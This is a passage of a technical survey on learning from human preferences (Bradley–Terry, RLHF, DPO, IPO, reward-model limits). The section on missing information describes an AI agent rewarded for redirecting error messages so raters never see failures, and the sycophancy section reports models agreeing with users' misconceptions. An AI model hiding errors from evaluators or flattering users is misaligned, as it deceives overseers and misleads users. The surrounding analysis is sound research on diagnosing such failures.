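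Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time. They may value length, or they may value accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. They may even want short answers and consistently choose against their own wishes. Xing's theorem is a version of the same result for pairwise comparisons. It states that for any utilities, some set of default tilts makes them consistent with the observed choices.

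The usual reply is that nobody begins with so few assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that raters choose the better response more often than not, which rules out the perverse explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of reply and hope that, with minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward, enough data can settle the rest. They note that people often agree about one another's mistakes, which would be impossible unless they shared such assumptions. They call these assumptions *normative* because they express a view about what counts as an error and cannot come from observation alone.

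To tell whether raters value length itself or mistake it for a sign of quality, a developer could assume that raters judge better when they have more time and a way to check facts. If the preference for longer answers faded under those conditions, the developer would have grounds for calling it a bias. Assuming only that raters are right more often than not wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

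### Judging without the relevant facts

Missing information is the kind of error that is easiest to describe exactly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, imagined an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. The rater follows the Bradley–Terry model but scores what they believe happened. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$, and let $b(s\mid o)$ be the probability that the rater gives to $s$ after seeing the observations $o$. The apparent value is then

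$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(o) = \sum_s b(s\mid o)\,G(s),$$

and the rater prefers one log to another with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa\,[G_{\mathrm{obs}}(o_1)-G_{\mathrm{obs}}(o_2)]\big)$. Reward modelling on these choices recovers the apparent value, and training then maximises it.

Suppose the rater assigns 0 to skipping an optional package, −5 to a failed installation with visible errors and −6 to a failed installation whose errors the agent hid. If the package doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failure. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure gives that log an expected value of −0.6, compared with −5 for a log with visible errors. The comparisons therefore reward hiding errors, although the rater considers that the worst outcome. The rater would prefer the log with visible errors only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above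 83%.

Lang and colleagues proved a general result about such cases. For any policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its average true value and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent value. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. By definition,

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

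A policy that only looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than one that is best but doesn't look it, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either the rater overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or underestimates it less, which they call *overjustification*. An agent overjustifies when, for instance, it proves that an installation worked by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. Both definitions concern the rater's errors and require no intent from the agent. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also covers DPO, because DPO's implicit reward is fitted to the same mistaken judgments.

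In the same framework, if the developer knows the rater's beliefs $b$, the choices determine the true values up to a constant and any differences that average to zero under those beliefs, whatever the rater sees. In the example with the long log, no such differences exist, so the developer can recover the values up to a constant. By contrast, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons reveal only an average of the two values. When no such differences exist, a slightly wrong model of the rater's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values.

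Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases. Standard training found the best action in none of them, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons had left the values ambiguous. The simulations supplied the rater's exact beliefs, but a real developer would have to estimate them for each rater.

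### Sycophancy and length

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public data set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, then fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from these features. This model was right on 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about as good as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

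Raters favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and this feature was consistently among the most predictive of their choices. They also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was modest.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and asked crowd-workers without internet access to choose between an answer that agreed and one that explained the mistake. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had used a reward model to select each from 4,096 attempts. Some choices of the agreeing answer may reflect ignorance more than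 a taste for flattery, because the workers were not the users who held the misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, itself trained partly on human comparisons, scored the agreeing answer above the explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training. This is the developer's diagnosis of a single release, but it agrees with the experiments.

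Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias in the comparisons reaches the trained model. They consider a prompt $x$ in which the user holds a false belief, and sample an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ from the reference policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they measure the raters' bias by the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins:

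$$T(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1\mid x)}\right].$$

If a Bradley–Terry reward fits the raters' preferences, agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than corrections exactly when $T(x)$ is positive. When it is, a small amount of optimisation makes agreement more common.

Counting the pairs in which most raters prefer agreement can give the wrong answer about this bias. Suppose raters compare an agreeing response with each of ten corrections. Against nine of them, they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they choose it 99% of the time. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are −0.09, so the mean reward slightly favours correction even though most raters prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

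To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When a reward model was used to select the best of several responses, increasing the number of responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These experiments tested reward models rather than raters, so linking the results to human bias depends on the theorem and on evidence like that of Sharma and colleagues.

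Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for the raters' bias. Raters may favour responses that seem supportive, or they may share the user's misconception and reward answers that agree with it. They conjecture that, if the second explanation matters, training should produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

Preference data are not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from the initial training on text through to release, on multiple-choice questions. Even models that had only the initial training moved towards an answer that the prompt attributed to a professor or to the user. Giving up a correct answer after the user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" came mostly from later training, and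 it appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 series, the fine-tuned version gave up correct answers most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate increased at every stage. The main tests covered models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so they provide little evidence about models that reason at length. They do show that a model could still give up correct answers under pressure even if its developer removed every flattering choice from the comparisons.

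A bias towards length is harder to establish, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF. They then gave the models four extra signals: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request and how closely it matched the prompt. With these signals, the best model scored 0.84 at separating preferred from rejected responses, where 0.5 is chance. Models without them scored less than 0.74. Length and the other features had weak effects individually and mattered mainly in combination. Such results show that length helps to predict choices, but not whether raters would disown its influence. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this cannot be determined from behaviour.

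### Choices with no settled preference behind them

All these cases assume that the rater has an intention to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form a preference only when asked for one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two existing data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which contain numerical ratings on scales up to 100 instead of pairwise comparisons. They used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

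| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Chatbot responses | How harmful a prompt is |
| Similar pairs rated by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PluriHarms total overstates the problem, because it includes pairs of prompts that differ in how harmful they are. For the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

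In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved the same prompt and response. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, meaning ratings with no preference behind them, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive. Four cases looked like task errors, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These counts cover only ratings already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' judgment, since the main test for a non-attitude was whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference.

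Inconsistency also affected the overall results in PluriHarms. For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. According to the abstract, filtering also shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points. According to the results section, however, the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. If the two halves contributed equally to the overall mean, dropping the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

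The direction of this difference suggests that inconsistency is more than random noise, but it doesn't show which group is right. People who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which could produce part of the pattern. Removing raters at random would also reverse some narrow majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

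Unstable choices can still carry information. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a small gap in reward. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat preferences that people construct on the spot, but they point out that the model treats two other cases the same way. Some raters have no preference to measure, and some choices depend on things the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording or the order of the responses. The second case is more serious for training. If raters without a preference choose at random, the fitted rewards come out equal, which correctly represents indifference. If they all pick the response on the left or the one with the warmer tone, the reward model can learn that pattern.

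A small retest shows how hard these cases are to tell apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 73.9% when the first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight, though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers later tested their reward models only on strong preferences.

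Ignoring ties on the second occasion, we would expect 68% if people had weak preferences on every pair and chose the response they favoured 80% of the time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. We would also expect 68% if they had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and non-attitudes on the rest, where they flipped a coin. A third session would not distinguish these accounts, since both predict the same choice on all three occasions for 52% of pairs. With a fourth, the predictions would differ slightly, at 41% for weak preferences and 44% for the mix of firm preferences and non-attitudes.

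Raters may also have a clear opinion that the form doesn't let them express. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. When someone asks for the year of Malaysia's independence, for example, both 1957 (the independence of Malaya) and 1963 (the formation of Malaysia) can be reasonable answers. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three people, though not necessarily the same majority. This is largely because people accepted nearly two of the three responses on average, but that itself suggests they often saw no need for a single winner. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters could say that two responses were about the same, and they did so in 148 of 821 judgments, each of which a forced choice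 would have recorded as a win for one response.

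## The argument that DPO and reward modelling reach the same result

Reward modelling and DPO both train on the choices that raters record, including any errors in them. Rafailov and colleagues argued that the two methods have the same solution when they use the same comparisons. If so, the choice of method doesn't affect the objective the model learns, and a developer can choose based on cost and stability. The algebra is short, but it assumes conditions that real training often fails to meet.

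### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective that reward modelling maximises in its second stage. For a single prompt $x$, with both terms under one average, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

To show that the best policy has the form given earlier, define

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

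Here $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant. Solving the second equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1, $Z$ is 3.70.

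The same formula also expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Adding log 3.70, or 1.31, to each restores the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could write, which is expensive even to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels:

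$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Finally, substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, and replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, gives the DPO loss.

Writing rewards in this form doesn't rule any out. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, every reward differs from exactly one implicit reward by only a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore represents both rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and rewards of 7, 6 and 5 as 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31.

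### The premises

The algebra shows that the two losses correspond. The full claim is that both methods produce the same policy, and that this policy is the best one for the rater's utilities. It needs five premises:

1. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward.
2. The class of policies contains the best policy for that reward, and the class of reward models contains the reward.
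3. The comparisons cover every response that the reference policy can give, and connect them all to one another.
4. The number of comparisons is unlimited.
5. Training reaches the minimum of each loss and, in reward modelling, the maximum of the penalised objective.

Unlimited comparisons reveal the true preference probability for each pair, and the loss is lowest when the fitted probabilities match the true ones. If the data cover and connect all the responses, these probabilities determine the difference in reward between any two responses. Reward modelling fits these differences and then finds $\pi^*$. DPO fits a policy whose implicit rewards have the same differences, and $\pi^*$ is the only such policy.

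The two methods can agree even without the Bradley–Terry premise. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved that they reach the same policy for any preferences, as long as some finite reward minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. This is because a reward's Bradley–Terry loss always equals the DPO loss of the best policy for that reward, so a better solution to one problem would also give a better solution to the other. When no reward fits the preferences, both methods fit the closest Bradley–Terry model, the projection that Pukdee and colleagues describe, and the resulting policy may not be the best for anyone's utilities. Restricted model classes and gaps in coverage, which later sections examine, can also lead the two methods to different policies.

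The fifth premise is hard to satisfy in reward modelling, because reinforcement learning may not reach the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training a small model (GPT-2-large) to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so they knew the true reward. At every level of divergence from the reference policy, DPO earned more reward than PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. No policy can earn more than the optimum at a given divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of it.

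DPO training can also end at the wrong solution. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training, whereas PPO applies a KL penalty throughout.

### When one response always wins

Suppose A beats B in every comparison. The loss is 0.31 when the fitted gap in reward is 1, 0.05 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. DPO therefore moves towards a policy that never gives B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens for any β, so the penalty no longer affects the final policy. A larger β only reduces the change in probabilities needed for each increase in the gap.

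A Bradley–Terry rater with finite utilities will sometimes choose B over A, so unlimited data never contain a unanimous pair, but small samples often do. If the rater prefers A 80% of the time, three comparisons have a 51% chance of all favouring A. When a data set contains only one judgment of each pair, every pair is unanimous. A language model cannot fit each pair in isolation because it uses the same parameters for all of them, but a large model may be flexible enough to come close.

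Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated a population that was indifferent between 1,000 responses. The reference policy gave each response equally often, so it was already the best policy. They drew 1,000 random comparisons, in which some responses won by luck every time they appeared and others always lost. DPO concentrated probability on a few of the winners and gave some of the losers almost none. Raising β did little to correct this. With more comparisons, DPO approached the reference policy.

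In theory, reward modelling has the same problem, since no finite reward gap exactly fits a pair on which raters are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the penalty still affects the policy in the second stage. If the reward model scores A 3 points above B and the reference policy gives them equally often, the final policy gives A 95% of the time when β is 1 and 57% when β is 10. DPO would approach 100% in both cases unless the developer stopped it early. Two methods with equivalent losses can therefore produce different policies from the same limited data. The experiments did not test this argument, since they compared DPO with a new method and not with reward modelling.

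### Identity preference optimization

The new method follows from a more general objective. Let $P(y \text{ beats } y')$ be the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplied the responses in the comparison data, and let Ψ be any non-decreasing function. The policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\text{ beats }y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

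If Ψ turns a probability into log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this objective has the same best policy as DPO and reward modelling. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the log-odds, slightly more than the 2.20 added by raising it from 50% to 90%.

*Identity preference optimization*, or IPO, uses the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. A response's *Borda count* is its average probability of beating an alternative from the comparison data. IPO therefore maximises the average Borda count of the policy's responses, minus the penalty. Its best policy has the same form as $\pi^*$, with the Borda count in place of the reward.

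Like DPO, IPO trains directly on the comparisons. Its loss on one of them is proportional to

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Under IPO, each win sets a target of 1/(2β) for the gap between the two log-ratios, or one half in implicit reward. Widening the gap past this target increases the loss on that comparison, whereas under DPO a wider gap always reduces it.

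The table shows how often each method's best policy gives A when A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives them equally often, and they appear equally often in the comparison data.

| β | DPO, A wins 80% | DPO, A always wins | IPO, A wins 80% | IPO, A always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 51.2% |

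Under IPO, a change from 80% to 100% has only a modest effect, and β still controls how far the policy moves.

IPO's drawback is that its optimum is no longer the best policy for the rater's utilities, even when the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and appear equally often in the data, IPO with a β of 1 produces them 40.3%, 32.9% and 26.8% of the time. A smaller β would restore the DPO policy in this example, but in general no β does, because Borda counts compress large gaps in utility and depend on which alternatives appear in the data.

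IPO has a different justification when raters' preferences don't fit any reward. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that minimising the IPO loss on comparisons collected during training is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. At that equilibrium, the policy cannot do better against a copy of itself by changing its responses.

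A method that is more stable in theory can still perform worse in practice. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods and tested each version on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. After an adjustment for answer length, the DPO model's win rate against the baseline was 25.1% and the IPO model's was 20.4%.

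### Must the best policy favour the better response?

The main claim of Yang and colleagues is that the equivalence needs another condition. For a pair in which raters usually prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, let $\delta_\pi$ be the log of the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two:

$$\delta_\pi=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}.$$

It is positive when the policy favours the better response. If the true gap in reward is $\Delta r$, the formula for the best policy gives

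$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

Yang and colleagues state that DPO and reward modelling optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair in the data. Otherwise, they say, reward modelling converges to $\pi^*$ while DPO keeps increasing $\delta_\pi$ without limit.

If the reference log-ratio is −3, the reference policy gives the worse response about 20 times as often as the better one. With a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5, the best policy has a log-ratio of −3 + 1/0.5 = −1, so it still gives the worse response about 2.7 times as often. This violates the condition, so the two methods should disagree.

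To find where DPO ends up, one has to count both outcomes of the comparison. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, write the DPO loss with a label that records whether the first or the second response won. A Bradley–Terry rater with a reward gap of 1 chooses the better response 73.1% of the time and the worse one 26.9% of the time. With unlimited data, the average loss on this pair is

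$$-0.731\log\sigma\big(0.5(\delta_\pi+3)\big)-0.269\log\sigma\big(-0.5(\delta_\pi+3)\big).$$

The DPO loss is 0.693 at the reference policy's log-ratio of −3. It falls to a minimum of 0.582 at −1, then rises to 0.605 at 0 and 0.751 at 2. The slope is zero only when $\sigma(0.5(\delta_\pi+3))$ equals 0.731, which requires $0.5(\delta_\pi+3)=1$ and so $\delta_\pi=-1$. Reward modelling fits a reward gap of 1, and the formula for the best policy then gives the same log-ratio of −1. If the policy class is unrestricted, DPO can reach the corresponding value for every pair at once, because $\pi^*$ does. Both methods therefore have the same optimum, although it favours the worse response.

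Yang and colleagues agree that the substitution in the derivation is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. They argue that the methods differ because the loss always falls as $\delta_\pi$ rises. Their proof starts from $\pi^*$ and shows that making the preferred response slightly more probable decreases the loss. But the proof includes only comparisons that the better response won. In Bradley–Terry data, the better response also loses some comparisons, and the same change increases the loss on those. At $\pi^*$ the two effects cancel. If the better response won every time, DPO would have no finite optimum, even when the reference policy already favoured that response. Their condition therefore does not identify when the equivalence fails.

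### What remains of the objection

Yang and colleagues are right that a policy can improve on the reference policy without making the better response the more likely one. In the example, training multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 7.4, yet the worse one remains more likely. Both methods stop there because moving further would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward. A developer who wants the better response to be more likely must use a β below one third, improve the reference policy or choose another objective.

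Yang and colleagues examined preference data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a β of 0.1 and found that for 45.5% of pairs, the best policy would not favour the preferred response. This doesn't mean that the model gives bad answers to nearly half of the prompts. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward term $\Delta r/\beta$ added only 0.20 on average. Part of the spread in the log-ratios probably reflects length, since longer responses usually have lower probabilities.

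Yang and colleagues also identify a practical problem with DPO's gradients. When the preferred response wins a comparison, the weight on the update is $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}))$, which depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference and not on which response it now favours. With a β of 0.1 and a reference log-ratio of −47, the weight starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally probable. Training should slow near the optimum when Bradley–Terry data is unlimited, but with a single label per pair it may stall while the policy still favours the rejected response. A developer can't detect this from the falling loss and has to check the policy's probabilities directly.

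Yang and colleagues propose *constrained preference optimization* (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the preferred response must gain more ground. To test it, they made reference policies worse by fine-tuning them on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the rest. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a newer AI judge than in their main comparison, were:

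| Share of data used to worsen the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did better in every case, although its win rate was 34.0% with the ordinary reference policy and the same judge. The results suggest that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. The experiment didn't include reward modelling, so it doesn't show that reward modelling would have avoided the problem. At the same β, the optimum for reward modelling also depends on the reference policy in the same way as DPO's.

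## What each method learns when its model class is too limited

DPO and reward modelling are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the policy class contains that policy and the reward class contains the true reward. Real networks are unlikely to meet either condition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. A table with a separate entry for each response could represent any reward or policy. A network with 8 billion parameters has to compute all of those values from the same parameters, so making one response more probable also affects many others.

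Developers often restrict the model classes further. To save memory, they may train only the last few layers or a small set of added weights. They also often use a reward model that is smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

Shi and colleagues analysed how these limits affect each method. They assume unlimited Bradley–Terry data and perfect optimisation, so any difference in the results comes from the model classes. They score a policy by its *penalised value*, the KL-penalised objective computed with the true reward. When both classes are adequate, both methods reach the highest possible value. In the other three cases, the outcome depends on which class is limited.

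### When only the policy class is limited

In this case, reward modelling's first stage is guaranteed to recover the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and its second stage is guaranteed to find the policy in the class with the highest penalised value. DPO chooses from the same class by a different criterion, so its policy can match that value but not exceed it.

It can also do much worse. In an example from Shi and colleagues, responses A and B are both worth 12 and C is worth 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and β is 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, between −2 and 2, which sets the probabilities in the proportions

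$$\pi(A):\pi(B):\pi(C) = e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1.$$

This policy cannot favour both A and B over C, so the best it can do is favour one of them. At θ = 2 it gives A 86.7% of the time, B 1.6% and C 11.7%, for a penalised value of 9.9. Reward modelling finds either this setting or θ = −2, which swaps the probabilities of A and B. DPO leaves θ at 0, where the policy gives C, the worthless response, a third of the time and the penalised value is 8.

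This is because DPO's loss measures how well the policy predicts the raters' choices. At θ = 2 the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 2, −2 and 0, which predict that B beats C only 12% of the time, although raters almost always prefer B. This mistake raises the loss by more than correctly predicting that A beats C lowers it. The mistake does not affect the penalised objective, because A is just as good as B and the policy rarely gives B.

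In *online DPO*, the developer samples responses using the current policy during training and collects new comparisons between them. Shi and colleagues proved that this doesn't help in the example, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make the online DPO loss approximate the penalised objective. The approximation can be inaccurate when rewards are large or the policy fits them poorly.

### When only the reward class is limited

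Suppose that the policy can take any form, but the reward model must score C midway between A and B. If it gives A and B equal scores, as it should, then C gets the same score. The best fit to the comparisons gives all three the same reward, so the second stage of reward modelling returns the reference policy unchanged. DPO fits the comparisons exactly and reaches the best policy, which almost never gives C. In general, DPO is at least as good as reward modelling when only the reward model is limited, because the second stage cannot recover information about preferences that the reward model failed to capture.

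Since reward models are rarely larger than policies, one might expect this to be the usual situation. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder function to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so the best probability for an early token depends on what is likely to follow it. For each token, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability by $\exp(q/\beta)$ and rescales. For the final token, $q$ is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token $y_t$, it is

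$$q(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(q(s)/\beta)\big],$$

where $s$ is the next token.

Suppose a two-word response earns a reward of 2 if its second word is correct and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. After one opening word, the reference policy continues correctly 90% of the time, and after another only 10%. A reward model can ignore the opening word, but the policy has to account for it because $q$ is 1.91 for the first opening and 0.49 for the second. The odds of choosing the first opening over the second should be 4.1 times what they were under the reference policy. The policy therefore has to learn about the reference policy as well as the raters, and a network large enough to represent the reward may be too small to represent the policy.

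### When both classes are limited

If neither the reward class nor the policy class is adequate, the result depends on how the two relate. They correspond if every reward in the reward class matches the implicit reward of some policy in the policy class, up to a constant for each prompt, and every policy's implicit reward matches some reward in the reward class in the same way. When the classes correspond, both methods fit the same set of functions to the same comparisons, so they produce the same policy.

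Online DPO can do better than either ordinary DPO or reward modelling. Suppose again that the policy has one parameter, with a matching reward class, and that A, B and C are worth 24, 12 and 0. Ordinary DPO and reward modelling both reach a θ of about 0.76, which gives A 59% of the time. A higher θ would put B further below C, although raters choose B over C, and a third of the data compares those two. Online DPO takes its comparisons from the current policy, which rarely produces a pair without A once it favours A. Comparisons of B with C therefore limit θ less, and online DPO reaches θ = 2, which gives A 87% of the time.

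When the reward and policy classes don't correspond, neither reward modelling nor DPO is consistently better. In one example from Shi and colleagues, A and B are worth 1, C is worth 0, and β is 0.1. The reward class contains only one reward, which scores A at 0.1, B at −0.1 and C at 0. This reward wrongly places B below C, yet training on it gives a penalised value of 0.73, whereas DPO, with a larger class, gets 0.67. In another of their examples, enlarging the reward class makes reward modelling worse than DPO, but the penalised values differ by only about 4.5 millionths.

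A reward that fits the comparisons better can therefore produce a worse policy. Shi and colleagues explain why for reward classes whose best policies all lie within the policy class. Improving the final policy then amounts to reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_r}\Big[\big((r^*(y)-r^*(y'))-(r(y)-r(y'))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $r$ is the fitted one, and $\pi_r$ is the policy that $r$ leads to, held fixed at each step. The errors that matter are those on pairs the trained policy would itself produce. Ordinary training weights errors by how often each pair appears in the data.

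Shi and colleagues tested the cases on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large, using a public harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reward modelling beat online DPO when only the policy was limited. In that test, however, reward modelling used the classifier itself instead of a fitted reward, so the result shows the benefit of a perfect reward model but not how easily a developer could train one. Online DPO won when only the reward model was limited and also when both were limited. They attribute the latter result to their reward model being weaker than their policy.

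They also interpret earlier results in these terms. For instance, they suggest that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on film reviews because the reward model was weak. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also lost when it trained directly on the sentiment classifier's scores.

### How the choice of comparisons changes DPO's result

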